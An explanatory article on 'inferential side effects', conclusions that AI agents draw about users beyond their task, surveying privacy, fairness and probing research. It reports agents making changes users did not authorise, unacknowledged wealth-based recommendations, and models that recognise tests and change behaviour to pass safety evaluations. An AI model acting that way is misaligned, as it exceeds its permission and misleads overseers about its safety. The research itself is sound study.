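# Inferential side effects: when AI agents draw conclusions beyond their task

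## What is an inferential side effect?

An inferential side effect is a conclusion that an AI agent forms, states or uses although its task did not require it. The agents discussed here are mostly language-model agents, programs in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, reads documents, chooses a next step and carries it out with tools such as an email account or a calendar. Such an agent often has access to far more material than it needs for its task, and may work out that its user is ill, that a colleague is committing fraud, or that its developers are testing it. In AI safety research, a "side effect" is a change that an agent causes but that was not part of its objective. "Inferential side effect", which is not an established term, extends this older idea to conclusions.

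A "conclusion" here is information the model holds that something is the case, in a form that an observer could detect or that changes what the model does. The information may be wrong. Using the word does not imply that the model is conscious.

### A dinner booking in four stages

A user asks an assistant with access to her inbox to book a dinner for six on Friday. Besides the date and headcount, the assistant needs a rough budget and anything the guests have said about food, so it searches the inbox for their names. One guest, Anna, has written that she will skip the wine this time. In another thread she asked whether a cheese was pasteurised, and in a third she moved a lunch because it clashed with a scan. No email mentions a pregnancy. The assistant infers from the three threads that Anna is pregnant, though nobody asked it to.

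This conclusion is *available* as soon as the assistant can access the emails, whether or not any model ever combines them. Availability depends only on the material and what follows from it. Some theories of knowledge don't distinguish this stage from the next. As Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) point out in *Epistemic Side Effects*, classical epistemic logic treats an agent as believing every deductive consequence of its beliefs. But people and language models miss inferences, and Anna's pregnancy isn't a deductive consequence of her emails, which make it likely without proving it.

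The model has *formed* the conclusion once it has combined the clues internally. A language model turns text into activations, long lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. Researchers examine these numbers with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on examples. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If a probe trained on other inboxes can identify the pregnant guests from the activations, this is some evidence that the model has formed the conclusion.

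It is weaker evidence than it looks. A probe may pick up only what the input already gives away, as Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues. A probe for pregnancy could learn to react to traces of the word "pasteurised", and would then score well on a model that had never connected the word with Anna's health. Garg therefore places each probe score between a floor, which is what simple features of the input predict without the model, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction that the full input allows. The informative quantity is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

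(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one controlled test, the probe explained 0.64 of the variation in its target, which is about 78% of the way from the floor of 0.01 to the ceiling of 0.82. Garg also rechecked four influential studies, which had claimed that language models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth and the demographics of their users. Some of the claims held, but the text alone largely explained others, so the original studies may have mistaken conclusions that could be drawn from the text for conclusions the model had drawn.

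The assistant *states* the conclusion when it puts it into words. Many models write a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works towards its answer, and a remark that Anna is probably pregnant might appear only there. It might also appear in the email to the restaurant, with the other guests copied in, which would be worse for Anna.

A model can form a conclusion and never state it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, showed a small language model 1,200 logical arguments, half with valid conclusions and half with corrupted ones, and asked whether each conclusion followed. The model always answered yes, but a linear probe on its activations ranked a valid conclusion above a corrupted one about 96% of the time. The experimenters had asked for the verdict, so this was not a side effect. Most of the information missing from the answers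 was also present one step earlier, in the scores the model assigned to "yes" and "no". Even so, someone who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model could not tell the arguments apart.

An agent can also reveal private information without inferring anything. In a test from *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, an agent that had to describe a brunch event pasted in most of the user's to-do list, including a reminder to ask a dermatologist about a follow-up biopsy. This is ordinary disclosure, a related but separate problem, because the agent copied a stored fact and drew no conclusion from it.

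Finally, the assistant *uses* the conclusion when it acts differently because of it. It may pass over the sushi bar, ask for a table near the restroom and order alcohol-free drinks without saying why. Researchers can detect use by varying the clue while keeping the request the same. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues did this in *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), with invented users who gave agents access to a personal profile or an inbox and asked for flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. Eight of the thirteen models tested recommended more expensive options to wealthier users who made the same request. When users asked for the cheapest flight, the recommendations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones, and models rarely acknowledged any such trade-off. Part of the gap remained when the agents had only emails and so could not have looked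 up a wealth field. It disappeared when they could see only subject lines. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, retrieved the financial information, but its recommendations barely reflected it.

Researchers can also test whether a model uses an inference by steering it, which means adding a vector (a list of numbers that corresponds to a concept) to the model's internal activations and checking whether its behaviour changes. If adding a vector for "pregnant" changes which restaurant the model chooses, the choice is at least sensitive to that information.

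A third approach relies on mutual information, written I(A;B), the number of bits that one variable reveals about another on average. Suppose that exactly one of two guests is pregnant and that each is equally likely to be the one. An email that names her supplies one bit. A hint that picks the right guest nine times in ten supplies about half a bit, and an unrelated email supplies nothing. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) applies the measure to reasoning traces. A trace is complete, in its terms, if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer for an observer who has already read the trace:

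I(prompt; answer | trace) ≈ 0

If Anna's emails still help predict the choice of restaurant after one has read the trace, something in the emails affected that choice without appearing in the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that found such omissions. Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts and found that models' answers changed with these features, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

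The stages need separate names because a safeguard at one may do little at another. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test similar to the dinner story. Assistants answered routine messages about hotels, travel and meals on behalf of invented users, whose stored records pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as pregnancy, diabetes or financial distress. A second model read only the reply and guessed the user's private attributes. The test counted only tasks that an assistant could complete without accommodating the attribute. When instructed not to overshare, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never named the attribute, but it was still among the second model's top three guesses in about 25% of cases, after a correction for lucky guesses. Without the instruction, the figure was about 41%, so the instruction reduced the attribute's influence on the reply but did not remove it. For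 pregnancy, the revealing details included fully cooked food, non-alcoholic drinks and access to a restroom.

Two features of the test limit what we can conclude from it. Huang and colleagues used a strict standard, sampling five replies per case and counting a leak if any of them gave the attribute away. Most of the stored records also stated the attribute outright, so the assistant often had nothing to infer. When the researchers removed these explicit mentions and left the surrounding details, the leakage under the privacy instruction hardly changed. But an assistant can pass on a clue without interpreting it, so although the records evidently shaped the replies, we don't know whether the model inferred the attribute.

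### The broken vase

The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A designer rewards a robot for moving a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in the way. Since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over if doing so is even slightly faster. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but the robot might also damage walls, electrical sockets and other things in the room, and nobody can list them all.

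The general remedy is an impact penalty, which charges the agent for change as such. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a form that covers most proposals. In words, it is task reward minus lambda times deviation from a baseline:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the current state of the world, and R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down. The baseline b is the state to compare against, such as the room as it would be if the robot had done nothing. The function d measures how far s is from b, and λ (lambda) sets the penalty for each unit of distance.

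The robot's behavior depends on the size of λ, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses one point for each second it moves. The short route takes two seconds and breaks the vase, while the route around the vase takes four. Without a penalty, the short route earns 8 points and the long one 6, so the robot breaks the vase. Now suppose it also loses λ points for each unit of deviation, and that the moved box and the broken vase each count as one unit. The short route then earns 8 − 2λ, the long route 6 − λ, and standing still 0. The robot breaks the vase if λ is below 2, goes around it if λ is between 2 and 6, and never moves if λ is above 6.

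Choosing the baseline is hard. Amodei and colleagues warned that if the baseline is the room's initial state, the robot will resist every change, including changes people make. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stayed passive avoids this, but passivity can itself be dangerous, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of a system driving a car on a highway. They also discuss a robot that earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then puts the vase back on the belt to return to the baseline.

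Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising an agent's potential for influence, which they proposed to measure by the mutual information between its possible actions and the future state of the world. They noted a flaw in this measure. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for at most one bit, because it can only be pressed or not pressed. Bits are a similarly poor measure of a conclusion's impact, since whether Anna is pregnant is also at most one bit.

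Side effects of the older kind now occur in office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test in which eleven language models handled 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change that the user had not authorised. For example, an agent asked to answer a customer's email might also comment on a linked internal ticket. Much of the total came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first; on the remaining tasks the average was 8.4%. The scoring counts successful changes and ignores what an agent only reads, so it would miss the conclusion about Anna that an assistant formed while going through a whole inbox to book one dinner.

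### From vases to beliefs

The closest published concept to the inferential side effect is the epistemic side effect, which Klassen and colleagues (2023) define as a change to agents' knowledge or beliefs that the actor's objective did not explicitly specify. Their everyday examples concern other people's beliefs. In one, someone eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, and a housemate keeps looking forward to it. In another, someone changes a password, and the account's owner can no longer log in. Klassen and colleagues also adapt their earlier method for avoiding physical side effects to avoid some epistemic ones. In a talk titled *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith (2023) limited the term to changes in what other agents know or believe.

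The paper's definition is wider than its examples, since it covers machines as well as humans and does not exclude the actor. Klassen and colleagues describe a robot that clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder and no longer knows exactly where they are. Read literally, the definition therefore includes the assistant that works out that Anna is pregnant. However, the robot loses knowledge while the assistant gains it, and Klassen and colleagues soon turn to cases with several agents, which they treat as the natural setting for the problem. An inferential side effect can also lead to an epistemic one, as when the assistant's request for alcohol-free drinks lets the other guests guess that Anna is pregnant.

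Klassen and colleagues think epistemic side effects may be more dangerous than physical ones, partly because nobody can see most of what is in an agent's head or memory. A language model's conclusions are slightly easier to see, because probes can detect some of them, though not always correctly.

Researchers in several fields study the unrequested conclusions an agent draws, but under other names. Privacy researchers ask what an agent can learn about people and what it inadvertently reveals. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a research agenda, notes that an agent whose user often wants messages read aloud can infer something about that user's eyesight, even though the user never disclosed it. Fairness researchers ask whether a decision depends on a trait that should not matter. Priyanshu and colleagues connect their wealth results with statistical discrimination, where removing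 a sensitive attribute does not end unequal treatment because correlated features stand in for it. Unlearning researchers try to remove a given piece of knowledge from a trained model, and inference becomes a problem when the model can deduce the missing fact from what remains.

Evaluation researchers study one conclusion a model can draw about its own situation, namely whether it is being tested. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an expert report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a model may pass a safety test without being safe in real use.

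## When does a conclusion go beyond the task?

An assistant that books a dinner has to reach some conclusions, for instance that "Friday" means the 14th, or that a steakhouse won't suit a vegetarian. Nobody would call these side effects. Separating them from the conclusion that Anna is pregnant takes a rule, and existing research suggests four. A conclusion might go beyond the task if:

- the objective does not specify it
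- an agent with only the information the task needs would not have reached it
- it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from
- the agent's internal state reveals more about the matter than its answer does

These rules can give different verdicts on the same dinner.

### What the objective leaves out

The simplest rule, which follows the definition of Klassen and colleagues, is that a conclusion is a side effect if the task did not explicitly specify it. They give no formal account of what counts as explicitly specified, but they note that the usual reward functions in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, depend on the state of the environment, not on anyone's beliefs. Read literally, the rule therefore makes almost every conclusion a side effect, including the agent's belief about which date Friday is when the user asked only for a table.

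Klassen and colleagues narrow the class by considering only negative side effects, and a belief can be negative even when it is true. In their example, Bob wrongly believes that the mall is closed during a pandemic. His virtual assistant corrects him, and he goes there and gets infected. But they say that whether an effect is negative often depends on perspective, so deciding which conclusions count depends almost entirely on a separate judgement about harm. The wording of the request matters too. If the user had written "look after my guests", one could argue that the objective covered Anna's pregnancy.

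### What a minimal agent would have known

Another rule borrows a baseline from impact penalties. It compares the assistant with a task-minimal agent, which has only the information the task needs, and counts the difference in their beliefs as the side effect. Data-protection law has a similar principle, data minimisation. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, summarises it as collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires. Real assistants often have access to far more information than a task needs, so they may know much more than the task-minimal agent.

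One way to measure the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no matter it is

D = p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the assistant's probability that Anna is pregnant and q is the baseline agent's. The result is in bits. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Before anyone reads an email, the chance that Anna is pregnant is 10%. The assistant needs to know that she has asked for no wine and no raw fish at the dinner, and these two facts raise the chance to 40%. Reading the whole inbox raises it to 90%.

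| Baseline agent | Baseline's probability | Assistant's probability | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about Anna | 10% | 90% | 2.54 bits |
| Knows only "no wine, no raw fish" | 40% | 90% | 0.79 bits |

The first figure is 0.9 · log₂(9) + 0.1 · log₂(1/9), or 2.853 − 0.317. The assistant believes the same thing in both rows, but the side effect is about three times as large in the first because its size depends on the baseline. The 2.54 bits also do not split into a part that the task needed and a remainder, since the step from 10% to 40% is 0.45 bits, and adding the second row's 0.79 gives only 1.24.

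A single surprising inbox can yield more than one bit about a yes-or-no fact. The one-bit limit applies to mutual information, which averages the divergence over all the inboxes the assistant might have read. If the fact had a 10% starting chance of being true, that average cannot exceed 0.47 bits.

It is hard to decide what the task needs. A booking website asks for a date and a headcount, while a considerate friend would also want to know what everyone eats. An agent can also be minimal either by having fewer facts or by reasoning less about them. An agent that relayed "no wine, no raw fish" without considering why would still be at 10%.

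### What the norms of the setting allow

Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. What is appropriate depends on the norms of a social setting, such as healthcare or friendship. Nissenbaum (2019) explains in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that a complete norm specifies five things: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent or confidentiality. For example, a patient may share a diagnosis with a doctor in confidence, but the doctor would usually break a norm by passing it to the patient's employer.

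Inference complicates this, because all of Anna's emails reached the user properly. Nissenbaum discusses a similar case, the American retailer Target's analysis of purchase records to identify pregnant customers. Many companies assume that if they hold such records legitimately, they may use anything they infer from them, so the loose norms for toiletries and vitamins also cover pregnancy. Common sense suggests the reverse, that the strict norms for pregnancy should restrict the use of vitamin purchases. Nissenbaum accepts neither as a general rule and argues that whether an inference is sound is a separate question from whether the resulting flow of information is appropriate. An inference from harmless data can still produce an inappropriate flow.

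Friends normally learn that someone is pregnant when she chooses to tell them. If the assistant works it out and tells the user, it breaks that norm, whichever baseline one prefers. A conclusion that Anna dislikes coriander could involve as many bits and break no norm at all. The main advantage of contextual integrity over a count of bits is that it distinguishes these two cases.

The theory's implications are less clear for a conclusion that never leaves the assistant. If the assistant counts as a recipient, information about Anna has reached a recipient that should not have it, but if the assistant is only the user's tool, nothing has flowed yet. Builders who apply the theory tend to check outgoing messages. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes an agent that annotates each planned flow with the details contextual integrity requires, simulates what the recipient could deduce, and judges the flow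 before acting. Such a check might catch a revealing drinks order, but it would not stop the assistant from forming the conclusion.

The theory also covers cases that involve little or no inference. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) consider a chatbot that remembers a user's health questions and draws on them when drafting an email to a colleague. They also describe a cancer survivor who has no legal duty to tell an insurer about a past diagnosis. A chatbot that remembers the illness drafts the insurance application, leaving out the cancer but mentioning regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. KC and colleagues assume that each step is lawful on its own and argue that the harm lies in the whole chain. Examining one agent at a time could easily miss that harm.

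*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) raises two objections. One is that contextual integrity only considers data with a recognisable meaning and so leaves out inferred information. This seems only partly right. Nissenbaum concedes that no norm applies to raw signals, such as the electrical pulse of a mouse click, until someone interprets them. But an inference such as "Anna is pregnant" has an obvious meaning, so norms apply to it. A model's activations are more like the mouse click, since they mean nothing to an observer until a probe or some other tool interprets them.

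The other objection is that a theory built on established norms cannot condemn an established practice. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, hold that a norm is legitimate only insofar as it supports the purposes and values of its setting, which leaves room to criticise common practices. They also admit that some information flows have no governing norm, so nobody can say whether they are appropriate. Software that reads a friend's emails may be such a case, because people have had little time to develop expectations about it. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls contextual integrity a "distant ideal" for language models, partly because social norms are hard to define.

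### What is left over after the answer

Contextual integrity gives a verdict but no number, and researchers who want to test or train a model usually need one. Conditional mutual information is a natural candidate:

I(Z;S|Y) = H(S|Y) − H(S|Z,Y)

Here S is the sensitive matter (whether a guest is pregnant), Y is the assistant's answer (the booking), and Z is its internal state. H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about S for someone who has seen only the booking, and the second is the uncertainty left after they also see the internal state. The difference is how much the state reveals about S beyond what the booking reveals. Researchers also use mutual information as a penalty during training.

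In simple cases the formula gives sensible results. If the user asks whether Anna is pregnant and the assistant always answers such questions correctly, the answer already contains S, so the remainder is zero. If the assistant makes the same booking for everyone while its internal state identifies every pregnant guest, the remainder is the full 0.47 bits.

But suppose the assistant acts on its conclusion and always chooses a restaurant that reveals the pregnancy. The booking now contains S, so the remainder is again zero, although Anna is worse off than if the assistant had drawn the conclusion without revealing it. One could replace Y with the booking a task-minimal agent would have made, but that brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

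A deeper problem is that mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could extract from Z. If Z includes the text of the emails, that reader could extract everything the emails imply about Anna. By the data processing inequality, a basic theorem, no computation on a piece of data can increase its mutual information with anything else. The measure therefore reaches its maximum once the assistant has the inbox in memory, before it has connected any of the clues.

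### Why an ideal reasoner never goes too far

Philosophers know a version of this problem as logical omniscience. In standard epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information. Suppose the agent knows A and also knows that A implies B. Both are true in all those situations, so B must be true in all of them too, and the agent knows B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives this principle as

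K(A → B) → (K A → K B)

where K means "the agent knows that", and points out that anyone who models knowledge in this way must accept it. Repeated application gives the agent everything in the deductive closure of its information, which is everything that follows from that information by logic. The agent also knows every logical truth, however long the proof.

Suppose one email reveals that exactly one of the six guests is about to resign, and five other emails each rule out a different guest, leaving only Anna. An ideal reasoner knows that Anna is resigning as soon as it has read the last of these emails. (Research on deep unlearning uses deductive closure to work out which other facts a model must lose so that it cannot deduce a deleted one.) Similarly, an ideal probabilistic reasoner is 90% confident that Anna is pregnant as soon as it has read the inbox.

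This undermines the comparison with a minimal agent. If both agents are ideal reasoners with the same emails, they know the same things, so none of the assistant's inferences are extra. It could exceed the task only by reading more than the minimal agent does.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum discuss a looser version of the same idea, the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything". Some privacy scholars have concluded from this belief that legal categories such as health data no longer make sense. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this view privacy nihilism and argue that many impressive demonstrations force a complex concept onto data that has little connection to it. For example, one model inferred depression from the colours in people's Instagram photos, whereas a clinician would combine several kinds of assessment. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that an inbox supports every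 conclusion an assistant might draw from it, but it is less reassuring for Anna, because an assistant can also draw conclusions that the inbox doesn't support.

A better repair is to count only what a limited reasoner can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an intercepted, encrypted message. In classical information theory the message reveals the enemy's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it reveals almost nothing. They therefore define information relative to a reader:

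I_V(X→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|X)

V is the set of prediction rules the reader may use. H_V(S|X) is the lowest average error, in bits, any of these rules achieves when predicting S from X, and H_V(S) is the lowest average error without X. If V contains every possible rule, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. With a narrower V, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the computation only makes existing information easier to use, so this doesn't contradict the data processing inequality.

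This makes it possible to separate reading from inferring. Suppose Anna's friends use a code. One email contains the word "green" or "red", and another explains whether green means that she is pregnant or that she is not. All four combinations are equally likely. Neither email alone reveals whether she is pregnant, but the two together do, so their mutual information with the answer is one bit. A reader that can only weight the two clues and add them up, like a linear probe, gets zero bits from the emails because the meaning of each clue depends on the other. Once the assistant has combined the clues and the result appears in its activations, the same reader can get the whole bit, and that gain is the inference.

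Combining this with the previous rule excludes what the task required. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional form of usable information, which measures what a limited reader can learn from one variable beyond what another already provides. In the dinner example, this is the usable information about pregnancy in the assistant's internal state beyond what the booking reveals.

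The result depends on which reader is used. A weak reader misses conclusions that the model has formed, while a strong one may solve the puzzle itself and make it look as if the model had solved it. Xu and colleagues found a related problem in fairness research, where engineers process data to hide attributes such as gender or race. On three standard datasets, the processing generally hid the attribute from the kind of neural network it was designed to block, but other kinds could still recover it. A low score therefore shows only that one type of reader failed.

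False conclusions cause a different problem. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single cases, which is negative when the reader would have predicted better by ignoring the input. If an assistant reads something that raises its probability that Anna is pregnant from 10% to 90%, it gains log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits, if she is pregnant and loses 3.17 bits if she isn't. But an assistant that wrongly believes Anna is pregnant has still drawn a conclusion nobody asked for. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 2.54 bits in both cases, because it compares only the assistant's beliefs before and after reading, whether or not they are true.

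*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a newer measure, epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Epiplexity does not depend on whether that structure matters for a particular task, so it cannot distinguish the date of the dinner from Anna's pregnancy by relevance.

### Does the agent have a reason to find out?

One can also ask, without considering beliefs, whether knowing something would help the agent achieve its objective. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) study this in *Agent Incentives* using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have nodes for the agent's decision, its utility (the score it tries to maximise) and other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. A variable has value of information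 if observing it would raise the highest expected utility the agent can achieve.

Suppose the assistant knows Anna's two requests, which make the chance that she is pregnant 40%, and must choose between a bistro and a cheese bar that serves mostly unpasteurised cheese. Its utility is how much Anna enjoys the evening. The bistro scores 7 either way, while the cheese bar scores 8 if she isn't pregnant and 2 if she is. Without further information, the cheese bar's expected score is 0.6 · 8 + 0.4 · 2 = 5.6, so the assistant picks the bistro and expects 7. If it could find out whether Anna was pregnant before choosing, it would pick the better place each time and expect 0.6 · 8 + 0.4 · 7 = 7.6. The information is worth 0.6 points, so the assistant has an incentive to obtain it. If its utility depended only on meeting the two stated requests, the information would be worth nothing, because both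 places can meet them.

The diagram alone is often enough to determine whether such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a variable can have value of information only if an open path connects it to the utility, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Observing Anna's stated requests closes the path if pregnancy affects her enjoyment only through those requests, but the path stays open if pregnancy also affects which cheeses she can eat. In the same framework, the task needs a fact if hiding it would lower the best score the agent can achieve, though the designer still has to decide what the score rewards.

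The main example is a model that predicts applicants' university grades from their gender and high school. In this example, race influences which school a student attends, the school influences grades, and gender has no effect. The model has no incentive to use gender or to learn an applicant's race, because race adds no useful information once the school is known. Yet every optimal model responds to race, because changing an applicant's race could change their school and therefore the prediction. If the designers hide the school, the model no longer responds to race, but learning an applicant's race becomes valuable. Hiding an input can therefore give a system an incentive to learn the information its designers wanted to exclude.

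Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams show whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is, and that whoever draws them must already know which variables affect which. They also acknowledge that the analysis covers only a single decision and agents that choose optimally.

For inferential side effects, the larger gap is that an agent can draw a conclusion without any incentive to do so. If knowing about the pregnancy doesn't change the best score the assistant can get, the objective gives it no reason to avoid working it out. Developers also train a language model on a huge range of text and tasks, and in many of these it helps to notice what a question about pasteurised cheese implies. The model may make the same connection while searching an inbox for someone's budget.

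## Do models form and voice conclusions nobody asked for?

Many studies of what language models infer about people ask a model to guess something about a person, which shows only that it can draw the conclusion. Some look for conclusions the model wasn't asked to draw, usually by reading its activations. A few look at what a model writes or does because of a conclusion. An assistant could be excellent at guessing pregnancies on request and never do so while booking a dinner, so a high score when asked to guess is weak evidence of what a model does unasked.

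### What models can infer when asked

Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex from Reddit users' public comments. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, guessed right on its first try about 85% of the time. Earlier software had made similar guesses from search logs, Facebook likes and Spotify playlists, but someone first had to collect labelled examples and train a classifier, whereas a language model needs only a prompt.

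*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports a similar test on private conversations. Users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and reported their own age, gender and country. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work, education or daily habits. Zaman and Garimella used Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to remove messages in which users directly declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then used the same model to predict the age bracket, gender and country of each of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. The filter checked one message at a time, but for the predictions the model could combine clues from a user's whole history, much as the dinner assistant combines Anna's three threads.

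The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (for example, the share of the model's "female" guesses that were correct) with recall (the share of women it identified):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. The figures below are averages over the groups, weighted by their size.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Conventional classifier | Llama-3.3-70B |
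|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

For age, the language model barely beat a conventional classifier trained on features of the histories. Its high score for country may be inflated. The filter's criteria did not cover places, so a message that mentioned living in Lagos could have passed. The paper's introduction describes a further step that removes named entities, but the methods section describes that step only as part of an audit, so it is unclear whether the model saw place names. The Brazilians also wrote in Portuguese, which made their country easier to guess.

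When the model reached a stable, correct answer about gender or country, it typically did so within the first 5% of a user's history, the smallest portion tested. It misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the correct age group. It also got the country wrong for about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often placing them in the United States or Britain. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found four recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with young people. A model's explanation does not always reflect how it reached its answer, but here the errors match the explanations. An assistant may therefore be wrong about a whole group of people in the same way.

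For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories. The model guessed age, education and voting preference best from ChatGPT conversations, and religion, gender and income best from search queries.

Models can infer personal attributes even from material that a person only looks at. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, used 435,000 adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, described each advert, guessed the viewer's attributes from one browsing session at a time, and then combined its notes on all of a person's sessions into a profile. The profiles gave the right gender for 75% of users (against 50% for random guesses drawn from Australian population statistics), the right age bracket out of seven for 41% (against 15%), and the right party preference out of five options for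 40% (against 20%). For income, the model was right for 9% of users, no better than always guessing the most common bracket.

Population statistics are an easy baseline to beat here because the volunteers were not typical Australians. Always guessing the gender that is more common in the census was right for only 36% of them, so always guessing the other gender would have been right for about 64%. The model's accuracy on gender was about 11 percentage points higher than that.

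Single sessions of 3 to 50 adverts revealed less. Gemini 2.0 Flash got a user's education right in 43% of sessions, compared with 25% for blind guessing. However, its macro F1, which counts rare groups as heavily as common ones, was only 18%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. The model may have reached 43% accuracy largely by giving the most common answers. Newer models did better on gender. On a sample of 100 sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 60% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 76%, while six human judges averaged 74%. The comparison with humans is approximate because the judges saw the images, whereas the models read descriptions of them.

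People find it hard to predict what their own words reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short comments, from each of which a language model could infer one of eight attributes, such as occupation or relationship status. Participants were only slightly better than chance at estimating which attributes a comment revealed. Once they knew the answer, they tried to rewrite the comment to prevent the inference, and succeeded 28% of the time. Most paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. Making details more general or the text ambiguous worked better. ChatGPT's rewrites blocked more inferences than the participants' did, while those of Rescriber, a tool for removing personal data, blocked fewer. The comments were synthetic, and the researchers chose ones from which a model could infer something, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary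 messages are this revealing. It does suggest that Anna would not notice what her question about cheese adds to her remark about a scan.

In all of these experiments, the researchers wanted the model to guess. Sometimes the user does too, and then the guess isn't a side effect. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users hidden preferences and had assistants try to discover them by asking questions. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B asked about regions, dishes and festivals first and didn't reach dietary restrictions until its fifth. Across tasks, which also included a game of twenty questions, the assistants succeeded between 32% and 98% of the time, and they generally did worse when a user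 had more preferences to discover. Those models are now old, but the range shows that skill at one kind of inference does not guarantee skill at another.

### Internal models of the user

People may object less to a model that guesses their age on request than to one that always guesses it. The forum post *Language Models Model Us* argues that users might prefer models not to routinely infer their gender, ethnicity or beliefs. It adds that a detailed picture of someone's beliefs would help an AI system that was trying to deceive them.

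Researchers have to look at a model's activations to find out whether it forms such pictures unasked. In 2024 Yida Chen and co-authors built a dashboard that displayed a chatbot's apparent inferences about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let the user change them. It relied on two sets of linear probes trained on Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B. The "reading" probes ran after a prompt that asked the model about the user, so they measured a requested inference. The "control" probes, used to steer the model, ran at the end of the user's own message, with no added question about the user. The control probes were right 91% to 96% of the time, which looks like strong evidence that the model had formed conclusions about its user without being asked.

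Garg compared both sets with a simple classifier that used no language model and relied only on which words and letter sequences a conversation contained.

| Attribute | Wording alone | Reading probe (asked) | Control probe (not asked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

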